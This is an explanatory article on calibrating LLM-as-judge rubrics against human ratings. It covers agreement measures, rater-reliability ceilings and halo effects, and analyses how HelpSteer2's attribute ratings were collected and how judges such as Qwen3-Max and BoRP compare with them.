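# Calibrating LLM-as-judge rubrics against human ratings of several attributes

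## How judges, rubrics and human ratings fit together

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades text. A researcher gives it a question, an answer and usually a rubric, and it returns one or more scores. A rubric is a written list of criteria with scoring instructions. Researchers use judges to compare chatbots, mark student essays and produce the reward signal for training other models. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so a judge's scores are often used in place of human ones. Calibrating a judge means adjusting the model, its rubric or its scores so that the scores match those human raters gave the same texts. Calibration also has a narrower meaning in machine learning, where a forecaster is well calibrated if the things it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. A judge can match its raters without being calibrated in this narrower sense.

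Many studies that use an LLM judge never check it against human ratings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a judge explicitly validated it against human judgment. Comparing judges with one another can't replace this check. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), five judges scored texts from three datasets under an original rubric and a version clarified without human ratings. The clarified wording brought the judges' scores closer to one another but no closer to people's.

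### What a judge does with a rubric

The simplest arrangement is a single overall score, say from 1 to 10, but it has known weaknesses. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten such scores for each response from the same judge, and at least a fifth of them differed from that response's most frequent score. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale, which produced many ties. Two of the judges gave responses labelled as rejected an average score between 7 and 8.

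A judge can instead give each criterion its own score. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading framework that does this by default. Separate scores let a researcher measure agreement with people on each criterion and find the unreliable ones, which a single overall score does not allow.

A judge can produce those separate scores in one call or in many. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark built on real chats in Brazilian Portuguese, sends the judge all the yes/no items at once and takes the percentage of yes verdicts as the score. This saves money because the prompt includes the conversation only once. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran their judges both ways but treated one call per criterion as the main condition because of halo, in which a general impression affects scores that should be separate. Asking about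 one criterion at a time multiplies the number of requests but, by their account, raises the cost far less.

A criterion's scale can be binary (met or not met), ordinal (ordered levels, such as 1 to 5) or nominal (categories with no order), and the choice can change the scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten models rate sentences for sentiment and toxicity on four numerical scales, then converted the ratings to a 1–7 range. Changing the scale alone shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. On a scale from −3 to 3, the judges rated toxicity too high by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between mild and severe.

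If the rubric yields several scores, a weighted sum usually combines them:

overall score = (w₁·v₁ + w₂·v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each v is the score on one criterion and each w is its weight. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, splits 100 points over ten criteria, with 20 for reaching the correct result, 15 for doctrinal knowledge and only 2 for formal correctness. Leaving out the three criteria that concern form did not change the ranking of the twelve systems. At least for rankings, weights can matter less than the effort spent choosing them would suggest.

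### One answer, three attributes

A multi-attribute human rating is a set of separate scores that a person gives to one text. HelpSteer2, a public dataset of chatbot answers, contains five scores for each answer. In an invented example, someone asks why there are seasons, and a chatbot answers, "The Earth's axis is tilted, so in summer your half of the planet is closer to the Sun." The answer is right about the tilt but wrong about its effect, which is to change the angle of the sunlight and the length of the day. A human rater and an LLM judge each score the answer from 0 to 4 on three attributes.

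| Attribute | Rater | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 3 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3 |
| Complexity | 1 | 3 |

The judge's and the rater's scores for correctness and coherence both average 3. If these averages were used as overall scores, the judge and the rater would appear to agree perfectly, even though their scores differ on each attribute.

Correctness and coherence are evaluative attributes, so higher ratings are better, whereas complexity and verbosity are descriptive. A complexity rating of 1 means that the answer is simple, which may be what a ten-year-old needs. Giving complexity a positive or negative weight would favor harder or simpler answers, respectively, regardless of the reader. A rubric writer who cares about difficulty has to specify the level wanted, and can then use the rating to help judge how far an answer is from it.

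Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* treats response length this way, as a nominal criterion, in a test set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with synthetic reference labels. The judge assigned the right length category 81% of the time. It caught 70% of the cases of brevity but only 14% of the cases of verbosity, so a judge can evidently be poor at plain description too.

### Three uses of the ratings

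To check each criterion, the researcher compares the judge's correctness scores with the raters' correctness scores over many texts, then does the same for coherence. This works only where the criterion and the attribute mean the same thing. If a criterion is whether an answer cites a source, and nobody rated that, the researcher can't check it against the human data. More detailed checks are more useful for fixing the rubric. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, compared a judge's yes/no verdicts on short science answers with verdicts known to be correct because of how Zhu had constructed the answers. Five of 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so a rubric writer would know which lines to rewrite.

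To work out how much correctness and coherence should each count, researchers need an overall rating, or a preference between answers, in addition to ratings of each attribute. They can then find the weights that best reproduce the overall judgment. Rao and Callison-Burch did this in *Autorubric* with 1,240 graded chemistry answers from a dataset that omitted the points for each criterion. Least-squares regression on the teaching assistants' scores gave weights close to whole numbers, and for three of the four exam questions the fit explained at least 98.5% of the variance. This was an easy case, since the assistants had presumably added up points from a fixed scheme, whereas people giving a general impression of a chatbot's answer have no such scheme.

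Correcting the scores leaves the judge and its rubric unchanged and uses a formula to convert the judge's output into a prediction of the human rating. The simplest formula adds the average gap between human and judge scores; more complex ones stretch the scale or use several criteria at once. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tested correction on 33 judge set-ups. Workers had rated AI responses on a nine-point scale, for tasks from occupations in which they reported experience. Correction removed most of the average gap, but the corrected scores still explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual ratings. Each response had only one rating, so part of the unexplained variance is noise among the workers rather than error in the judges.

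### Correlation, weighted kappa and RMSE

All three uses need a measure of how well the judge and the raters agree. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

The formula for r subtracts the mean from each set of scores and divides by the set's spread, so adding a point to every score or doubling every score leaves r unchanged. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks.

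Kappa measures how much two scorers agree beyond what chance would produce. Its basic form is (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of identical scores and pₑ is the share expected if the two scored independently but each still used every level as often as they do now. The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark where people choose the better of two answers, and found that 85% raw agreement on it corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

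Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. With n levels, the quadratic version credits a pair of scores i and j with 1 − (|i − j|/(n − 1))². On five levels, a one-step miss earns 0.94 and a four-step miss earns nothing. An equivalent and handier form is:

quadratic weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared gap) / (mean squared gap expected by chance)

A weighted kappa is hard to interpret without knowing which weights were used. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, where patients and physical therapists rated the same exercises, the same data gave a weighted kappa of 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights.

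RMSE (root mean squared error) is the square root of the mean squared gap, expressed in scale points. An RMSE of 0 means that every score matches.

Suppose people rate four answers 1, 2, 3 and 4. Judge A rates the same answers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and judge B rates them 2, 3, 2 and 3.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.33 |
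| RMSE | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average gap (judge minus people) | −1 | 0 |

Both judges are wrong by exactly one point on every answer, so they have the same RMSE. Judge A looks perfect if we measure only correlation, and judge B looks perfect if we measure only the average gap. Adding one point to each of judge A's scores makes them all correct, but no straight-line correction reduces judge B's RMSE.

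Judge A's fault is severity, a tendency to score lower than a reference across all texts. (The opposite tendency is leniency.) Severity causes real problems when a score has to clear a threshold. Lyu and Thompson give the example of a worker who rates five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, with 7 as the lowest acceptable score, while a judge rates them 1 to 5. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the worker, but the worker accepts three and the judge none. In their data, workers accepted 61.1% of the responses, while the judges' acceptance rates ran from 3.0% to 97.9%. Even a small average gap can produce a large error in the acceptance rate. One judge scored only 0.12 points too high on average, but its acceptance rate was off by 17.3 percentage points because its scores were bunched near the threshold.

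Kappa depends on how the scores are spread over the scale. If nearly all answers deserve a 4, chance agreement is high and kappa can be low even when the scores are close. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* therefore recommends publishing the distribution of scores and a simple measure of distance or agreement alongside kappa.

### How far the human ratings can carry a comparison

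A judge may also correlate poorly with raters because the raters disagree with one another. Reliability, written ρ, is the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from real differences between the texts and not from noise in the rating. Averaging over raters raises it, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts by how much. If one rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has

reliability = k·ρ / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

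Single ratings of open-ended text are often unreliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people scored responses on interpretive accuracy, nuance preservation, and coherence, and the reliability of one person's rating was between 0.49 and 0.55.

Unreliable ratings put a ceiling on correlation. Suppose a rating X is the sum of a true value T and noise E that is unrelated to T. An error-free judge would return T every time. Its correlation with the ratings is then the standard deviation of T divided by that of X, which equals √ρ, because ρ is the variance of T divided by the variance of X. Starting from a single-rater reliability of 0.5, the two formulas give:

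| Raters averaged | Reliability | Highest correlation for an error-free judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

So a correlation of 0.65 is a mediocre result against ten raters and close to the best possible against one.

The ceiling on a scorer's correlation with human ratings can be well above the correlation that a single rater reaches. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used fluency ratings from 80 trained raters. One rater's reliability was 0.371, but the average of all 80 had a reliability of 0.979, which gives a ceiling of about 0.99. A single trained rater correlated with the consensus at only 0.62, so an automatic scorer at 0.75 would beat the typical rater and still fall well short of the ceiling.

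The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that extra raters are interchangeable with those already in the panel. *A standard for test reliability in group research* contrasts two students trained to rate children's aggression with a child's parents, because more students could be added but more parents could not. The assumption also fits poorly when a panel mixes experts and crowdworkers.

Publishing the raw correlation next to its ceiling is safer than correcting it for noise. Spearman's correction for attenuation divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities to estimate what it would be without noise, but this estimate is unstable. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks*, the true correlation was 0.80, but the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, including impossible values above 1.

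Reliability also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. If every answer is about equally good, there is little real variance, so ρ is low however careful the raters are. Zhu shows the same effect in simulation for a reliability coefficient computed from checklist verdicts. With the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A reliability figure from one dataset therefore does not transfer to another. Severity is easier to measure because noise that averages out to zero lowers a correlation but does not shift the expected gap between judge and raters. Even unreliable ratings can therefore show that a judge is severe, if there are enough of them.

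### Halo, and why the test texts must be separate

In the seasons example, the judge gave 3 for everything. Halo would produce that pattern, but one answer isn't enough to prove it. A high correlation between the judge's scores for correctness and coherence isn't enough either, because capable writers tend to be both correct and coherent. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) therefore defines halo as correlation among a rater's separate scores beyond what real ability explains. In its test on essays, scoring each dimension in its own call cut halo by half.

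Averaging the results of repeated calls makes a judge's score more stable, but it doesn't correct errors from halo or severity. Of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, two reproduced their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95, yet both strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

Adjusting a judge requires human ratings, and the ratings used for the adjustment cannot also measure its success. A formula with three weights and a constant, fitted to four rated answers, will normally reproduce all four ratings exactly, even if the ratings are random. Researchers therefore adjust on one group of texts, the calibration set, and measure agreement on a held-out test set. The same applies to examples placed in a judge's prompt. Vaugrante and Hagendorff set aside 99 sentences on sentiment and 79 on toxicity for that purpose and tested on the rest.

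If texts are split at random, the same rater or task can end up on both sides of the split. A correction can then fit that rater's habits and look better than it would with new raters. Lyu and Thompson kept both tasks and workers separate. They labelled their comparisons of set-ups exploratory because they had looked at the test results many times, which can lead a researcher to pick a winner by luck. For their main comparison, between two ways of prompting one fine-tuned judge, they fixed the criteria in advance and ran it again on a different part of the data.

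## HelpSteer2: five human ratings for each answer, and judges tested against them

NVIDIA has published two datasets of chatbot answers that people rated from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It collected them to train reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during the chatbot's training. Because each answer has a separate score for every attribute, other researchers have used the second dataset, HelpSteer2, to test LLM judges one attribute at a time.

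### How NVIDIA collected the ratings

The first dataset, *HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), began with 10,459 prompts, many of them requests for a summary, a rewrite or an answer based on a supplied document. One of NVIDIA's own models wrote four answers to each prompt. About 200 raters in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, took a training course and a test on 35 sample answers before they began. After quality checks, 37,120 rated answers remained. Only one person rated each answer, so the dataset can't be used to measure agreement between raters.

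A year later, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, assigned at least three raters to each answer, because their early experiments suggested that agreement among raters mattered a great deal for training. They used about 1,000 raters, again in the United States. More than 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where ChatGPT users post their conversations, and about 29% of the samples had several turns. The team removed prompts containing code because the raters weren't programmers. Each prompt got two answers from different sources. NVIDIA's models wrote 86% of the answers, another company's model 8% and people 6%.

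HelpSteer2's raters scored the two answers to each prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a clearly higher score. In the first dataset, raters had scored each answer on its own. The published HelpSteer2 dataset has 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts, with 5% set aside for validation.

### The five attributes

The HelpSteer2 guidelines describe every level of every scale. The table gives the two ends in shortened form.

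| Attribute | What the rater scores | 0 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | Misses what the user wanted | Fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Whether the facts are right and everything requested is there | All wrong, or the task not attempted | No errors and nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Clarity, consistency of content and style, absence of repetition | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear throughout |
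| Complexity | Difficulty of the language | Children can follow it | The language of a specialist |
| Verbosity | Length and wordiness, given what the prompt asks | As short as it can be | Particularly long, wordy or detailed |

Some of these definitions differ from what the names suggest. Correctness includes completeness, so an answer with no false statements can still lose points for omissions. Complexity refers to vocabulary and sentence structure, whereas the 2023 paper described it as intellectual depth. A judge given only the word "complexity" could reasonably score a different quality from the one the raters scored.

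The verbosity rating depends on the prompt. In one example from the guidelines, the user asks for a yes-or-no answer on whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets a verbosity of 0. An answer that says the same thing in an eight-word sentence gets a 2 and loses a point on helpfulness.

Another example shows how widely the scores for one answer can differ. The user asks for a list of ways to prevent and treat eczema, and the answer blames eczema on a tainted body and soul and recommends better hygiene and spiritual guidance. It gets 0 for correctness and 1 for helpfulness, but 3 for coherence.

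### Why agreement rose

Wang and colleagues measured agreement between raters with quadratic weighted kappa at three stages of the project.

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After changes to the process | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After the final filter | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

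The rise comes partly from better rating and partly from discarding ratings that disagreed. Three people first rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it, and the team kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most. (Answers had 3.41 raters on average, so if every answer had either three or five, about a fifth had five.) Scale AI also removed the work of raters it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, the team dropped any prompt for which the helpfulness ratings of either answer still differed by more than two points, which removed about 10% of the samples. In all, the published dataset excludes about half of the annotations.

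Keeping only the three closest ratings raises agreement even if nobody rates any better. Suppose the first three raters give an answer 0, 3 and 4 for helpfulness, and two more give it 1 and 3. The team would keep 3, 3 and 4. The mean squared gap between pairs of raters would fall from 5.4 to 0.67. The answer's average score would rise from 2.2 to 3.3, so a judge that gave it a 2 would look too harsh, even though 2 is close to the average of all five ratings.

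The gain in the last row comes entirely from dropping samples. Kappa rose by about 0.08 for helpfulness and correctness, 0.04 for coherence and only 0.01 for complexity and verbosity, as expected from a filter based only on helpfulness.

It is harder to tell how much each cause contributed to the earlier, larger gain. While the team was discarding ratings, it was also settling difficult cases with Scale AI, such as whether a coherence score should take earlier turns of the conversation into account. Kappa rose by 0.19 for verbosity and 0.12 for complexity in this period. Selection on helpfulness probably didn't cause these rises, since the final filter changed both kappas very little. Clearer instructions and the removal of careless raters are more likely causes. Removing careless raters is also a form of selection, but it makes the remaining ratings more accurate as well as more alike.

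We don't know how much of the earlier gain in helpfulness and correctness was real. The final kappas measure agreement only among the ratings that were kept, so three new raters working from the same guidelines would probably agree less.

### Coherence scores near the top of the scale

The answers in HelpSteer2 came from stronger models than those in the first dataset, and the ratings reflect this.

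| Attribute | Mean, 2023 | Mean, 2024 | Standard deviation, 2024 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2023 | Correlation with helpfulness, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 | 1.27 | – | – |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 1.27 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.65 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.76 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

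Coherence averages 3.64 out of 4, so most answers score at or near the top of the scale, a pattern called a ceiling effect. If nearly every answer gets a 4, coherence can't explain much of the difference in helpfulness between answers, and its correlation with helpfulness drops even if people care about coherence as much as ever. Wang and colleagues give this explanation for the correlation's fall from 0.635 to 0.498.

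The ceiling effect also lowers kappa. Quadratic weighted kappa depends on the mean squared gap expected by chance, which is about twice the variance of the scores and so shrinks when the scores bunch together. This expected value is 2 × 0.65² ≈ 0.84 for coherence and 2 × 1.27² ≈ 3.23 for helpfulness. The final kappas, 0.43 for coherence and 0.79 for helpfulness, therefore imply a typical gap between two raters of 0.69 points on coherence and 0.82 on helpfulness. (If the published standard deviations describe averages of three ratings, the two gaps are almost equal, at 0.88 and 0.89.) So the raters were at least as close on coherence as on helpfulness, despite the lower kappa.

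A narrow spread in human scores also lowers a judge's correlation with people. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested three judges on whether two entries refer to the same thing. On pairs that didn't match, the judges' scores correlated with human scores at 0.78 to 0.87. On pairs that did match, the correlation was only 0.23 to 0.41, but people had given all of those pairs high scores. The paper notes that so little spread lowers a rank correlation by itself. Each group had only about 50 pairs.

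### What a correlation of 0.943 can mean

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness scores are almost the same. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that when every answer is coherent, helpfulness depends mostly on whether the answer is right. This is plausible, and correctness was already dominant in the 2023 data. There, the four other attributes, including correctness, together explain 73% of the variance in helpfulness, and correctness alone accounts for nearly all of that.

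The definitions also overlap. An answer gets full marks for correctness only if it does everything the prompt asks, which is close to the definition of full marks for helpfulness.

Halo could also explain the correlation, since the same person gave both scores. The size of the correlation doesn't show whether it does. In the essay data that Sunkavalli analyzed, trained raters' scores for separate traits correlated at 0.54 to 0.74 before any adjustment, but on one of the two essay sets, the halo left after adjusting for the writers' ability was between 0 and 0.07.

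Raters' errors on helpfulness and correctness seem to be partly shared, so that a rater who scores an answer too high on one attribute tends to score it too high on the other. If the errors were unrelated, the correlation between the two scores could not exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If we treat kappa as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula gives an average of three raters a reliability of 0.92 on both attributes, so the limit is 0.92. The observed correlation is 0.943, which is higher.

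This is weaker evidence of halo than it looks. The excess would disappear if one rater's true reliability were about 0.85 instead of 0.79, and kappa can underestimate reliability because differences in severity between raters also lower it. Shared errors can also have causes other than halo. A rater who misses a false statement will overrate the answer on both correctness and helpfulness, even if a general impression of the answer doesn't affect either score. A more direct check would correlate one rater's correctness scores with a different rater's helpfulness scores for the same answers. If halo is strong, that correlation should be lower than rater noise alone would make it.

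HelpSteer2 therefore has few answers that people found correct but unhelpful, or helpful but wrong, so a judge that can't distinguish correctness from helpfulness will score only slightly worse on it than one that can.

### BoRP: judges compared attribute by attribute

In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the ratings to test three LLM judges and their own scoring method. Two of the judges, Qwen3-14B and the much larger Qwen3-Max, come from Alibaba, where the researchers work. The third, M-Prometheus, is a 14-billion-parameter model trained specifically for grading.

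Sun and colleagues' own method, BoRP, computes a score from the model's internal activations instead of asking the model to write one. It takes two copies of a grading prompt, one ending in a score of 5 and the other in a score of 1, and records the activations at the last token of each. Subtracting one set from the other removes most of what the copies share, such as the topic. A regression then turns the difference into a score from 1 to 5. For each HelpSteer2 attribute, they fitted this regression to 500 or 1,200 human-rated answers, whereas the three judges had only the rubric.

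The table gives each Pearson correlation with the human ratings, followed in brackets by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with any number of raters. In this use it behaves much like quadratic weighted kappa. It drops if a judge is too lenient or too severe, but the correlation does not.

| | Complexity | Verbosity | Coherence | Correctness |
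|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.41 (0.29) | 0.45 (0.33) | 0.22 (0.22) | 0.33 (0.13) |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.77 (0.76) | 0.62 (0.15) | 0.46 (0.39) | 0.43 (0.40) |
| M-Prometheus | 0.66 (0.61) | 0.56 (0.24) | 0.53 (0.52) | 0.28 (0.28) |
| BoRP | 0.76 (0.75) | 0.70 (0.70) | 0.57 (0.54) | 0.55 (0.50) |
| Answers in the test | 50 | 346 | 50 | 150 |

Qwen3-Max did best on complexity and worst on correctness, which most users would care about more. The other two judges also did better on complexity than on correctness.

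The samples are small and unusual. They contain only the final answers of multi-turn conversations. Sun and colleagues chose them so that every score from 0 to 4 was equally common, then shifted the scores to a 1–5 scale. With 50 answers, the 95% interval around Qwen3-Max's 0.46 on coherence runs from about 0.21 to 0.65, which is too wide to tell whether it is better at coherence than at correctness. Its lead on complexity is clear despite the small sample, because the interval for complexity (0.63 to 0.86) doesn't overlap the one for correctness (0.29 to 0.55).

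The verbosity sample also seems too large. HelpSteer2's validation split should hold only about 310 multi-turn answers, so the sample's 346 balanced ones probably include repeats or come partly from elsewhere.

### Verbosity and its rewritten rubric

On verbosity, Qwen3-Max has a correlation of 0.62 and an alpha of 0.15. It puts the answers in roughly the right order but, according to Sun and colleagues, inflates the scores. If the judge's scores had a standard deviation of about 1, an alpha of 0.15 would mean they were about 1.5 points too high on average. On the other three attributes, the judge's alpha is close to its correlation, so inflation explains little of its poor performance on coherence and correctness.

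BoRP raises alpha on verbosity from 0.15 to 0.70. Most of that gain seems to come from correcting the scale, because the correlation rises only from 0.62 to 0.70. A much simpler correction, such as subtracting the average gap, might have produced a good part of the gain, but the comparison doesn't include one.

Sun and colleagues also tried a different rubric, drafted by a language model. Their system selected answers at the two extremes of the verbosity scale, and the model wrote a five-level rubric from three high and three low examples. The model did this three times and merged the drafts. The original guidelines describe the second-lowest level as an answer that is fairly short but could still lose some words. The new rubric lists things to look for, such as one redundant clause, a polite opening or a closing offer of further help.

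With the new rubric, Qwen3-Max's correlation rose from 0.62 to 0.66 and its alpha from 0.15 to 0.22. BoRP fell slightly, from 0.70 to 0.67 on both measures. So the more concrete wording helped the judge a little but left most of the inflation.

The new wording also changed what the scale measures. Under the original wording, an answer of ordinary length scores in the middle, and an answer full of useful detail can score as high as one full of repetition. Under the new wording, the lower and middle levels depend on how much filler the answer contains, so an answer of ordinary length with little filler could score below the middle. That would push scores down, which may be why alpha improved at all. Because the human ratings still follow the original definition, a judge that applied the new rubric perfectly would not match them perfectly.

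### How much of this could be noise among the raters?

The ceiling calculation from the previous section shows how well an error-free judge could do. Correctness has a kappa of 0.793. With three raters, the reliability of the average is

3 × 0.793 / (1 + 2 × 0.793) = 0.92

and its square root, 0.96, is the highest correlation an error-free judge would reach. The same calculation for coherence gives a reliability of 0.69 and a ceiling of 0.83.

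| Attribute | Kappa | Reliability of three raters | Ceiling | Qwen3-Max, balanced sample | Qwen3-Max, estimate for all of HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

The raters agreed more on correctness than on any other attribute, yet the judge reached less than half of the ceiling on it. Noise among the raters therefore does not explain the judge's weak result.

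For complexity, 0.77 and the ceiling of 0.83 come from different samples, so the small gap between them is not good evidence of near-perfect agreement. The kappas describe the whole dataset, where most answers have similar complexity scores. In the balanced sample, very simple and very complex answers are as common as ordinary ones, and this wider spread makes a high correlation easier to reach. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) similarly notes that agreement on a subset of its chatbot responses, chosen to cover low, middle and high scores, benefits from the widened range and holds only for that subset.

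A standard formula for range restriction allows a rough adjustment. If u is the standard deviation of the ratings in the full dataset divided by that in the balanced sample, then

adjusted r = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²·u²)

If all five scores were equally common, their standard deviation would be 1.41. For complexity, u is therefore 0.70/1.41 ≈ 0.49, and the correlation falls from 0.77 to 0.51. The last column of the table shows the result for each attribute. Correctness hardly changes because its ratings were already well spread. On these figures, the judge is well below the ceiling on every attribute, and complexity still leads, but by less.

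These estimates treat kappa as a reliability coefficient, which is only approximately right. Kappa counts differences in severity between raters as disagreement, which makes the ceilings too low. The selection described above makes them too high for ordinary raters, though the same selected ratings served as labels for the judges. The range formula also assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, which is doubtful for coherence because its scores cluster at 4. None of these problems is big enough to close the gap between 0.43 and 0.96.

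Something other than random noise must explain why the judge and the raters disagree on correctness. The judge may lack the relevant facts, or it may apply the criterion more narrowly than the raters, who counted missing content as an error.

The raters could also agree with each other and still be wrong. They were not specialists, and the guidelines gave them a box to tick if they couldn't verify the key information in an answer. If all three miss the same false statement, their agreement is perfect, and a judge that catches it scores lower. BoRP reached only 0.55 even after learning from 1,200 rated answers, which suggests that the mismatch isn't only a matter of learning how these raters use the scale.

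### A dataset with the opposite pattern

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, found that judges did better on the attributes people agreed on. They mainly wanted to know whether judges favor their own answers, which required good human ratings. Nine language models answered 596 prompts, and three trained raters scored each of the 5,364 answers on six attributes. The same nine models then judged the answers using the same rubric.

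| Attribute | Krippendorff's alpha among raters | All three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.47 | 67% |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 68% |
| Logical correctness | 0.31 | 90% |
| Conciseness | 0.15 | 88% |
| Faithfulness | 0.15 | 83% |
| Logical robustness | 0.14 | 87% |

The judges' rank correlations with human ratings exceeded 0.4 for completeness and helpfulness and were lower for attributes with low alphas. Spiliopoulou and colleagues take this as a sign that the same attributes are hard for people and for models.

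The last column suggests another explanation. All three raters gave the same conciseness score 88% of the time, far more often than for helpfulness. Alpha is still much lower for conciseness because nearly every answer got the same high score. Coherence in HelpSteer2 has the same problem. When an attribute's scores hardly vary, the raters' alpha and the judges' correlations both fall, so the two will appear related even if the attribute isn't hard for anyone to score. The paper attributes part of the pattern to these lopsided scores. If we treat alpha as reliability, even an error-free judge would have a correlation with the human ratings of only about 0.59 on conciseness, compared with 0.85 on helpfulness.

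In HelpSteer2, agreement among human raters is no guide to how well a judge does. Complexity has one of the lowest kappas and the best judge correlation, while correctness has the highest kappa and one of the worst correlations. This remains true after the range adjustment. Balancing the samples removed the lopsided scores that may have produced the pattern in *Play Favorites*. Four attributes in one dataset and six in another are too few to establish a rule, but they do show that a researcher can't infer from high agreement among raters that a judge will do well on the same attribute.

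### Other tests on HelpSteer2

Other measures of how well the judges match these ratings rank the attributes differently than correlation does. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o and the small open model Llama-3.1-8B rate 1,000 HelpSteer2 answers using the original guidelines. They recorded the probability each judge assigned to every possible score, not only the score it wrote, and compared this distribution with the spread of the human ratings.

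They measured how far one distribution would have to shift to become the other. On the 0–4 scale, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.54 points for coherence, 0.72 for verbosity, 0.75 for helpfulness, 0.78 for correctness and 0.80 for complexity. Coherence is best and complexity worst, which is close to the reverse of Qwen3-Max's order. The order depends on the measure as well as the judge. Nearly all coherence ratings are close to 4, so a judge that gives nearly everything a 4 will be close to the raters even if it doesn't identify the confusing answers.

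Using the full distribution instead of the single most likely score reduced the average distance for both judges on every attribute. For GPT-4o on helpfulness, the distance fell from 0.87 to 0.75 points.

The same experiment tested whether a judge's uncertainty is higher on answers that people disagree on. For GPT-4o, the correlation between the spread of its score distribution and the spread of the human ratings was 0.36 on correctness, 0.32 on coherence, 0.24 on helpfulness, and zero on complexity and verbosity. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern with lower correlations. A researcher with a limited budget could therefore use a judge's uncertainty to pick answers for extra human rating on correctness, though the link is weak, but could not do so for complexity or verbosity. The coherence correlation may partly reflect the ceiling effect, since raters who all give a 4 have no spread, and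 a judge is likely to have low uncertainty about such answers too.

Another way to use a judge's uncertainty is to decide how often to repeat a call. A judge's score for one answer may hardly vary between calls while its score for another varies a lot. The method in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) estimates this variance and sends the next call to the answer with the highest ratio of variance to calls already made. On four HelpSteer2 attributes, it reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half the calls, and it improved the correlation with human ratings. However, this error is the distance from the judge's own long-run average. If that average is 1.5 points too high, as it may be for Qwen3-Max on verbosity, extra calls will only estimate the inflated score more precisely.

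In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) used the five HelpSteer2 attributes without the human ratings. They trained models to predict the scores GPT-5.4 would give their answers on those attributes, and note that their results don't measure agreement with people.

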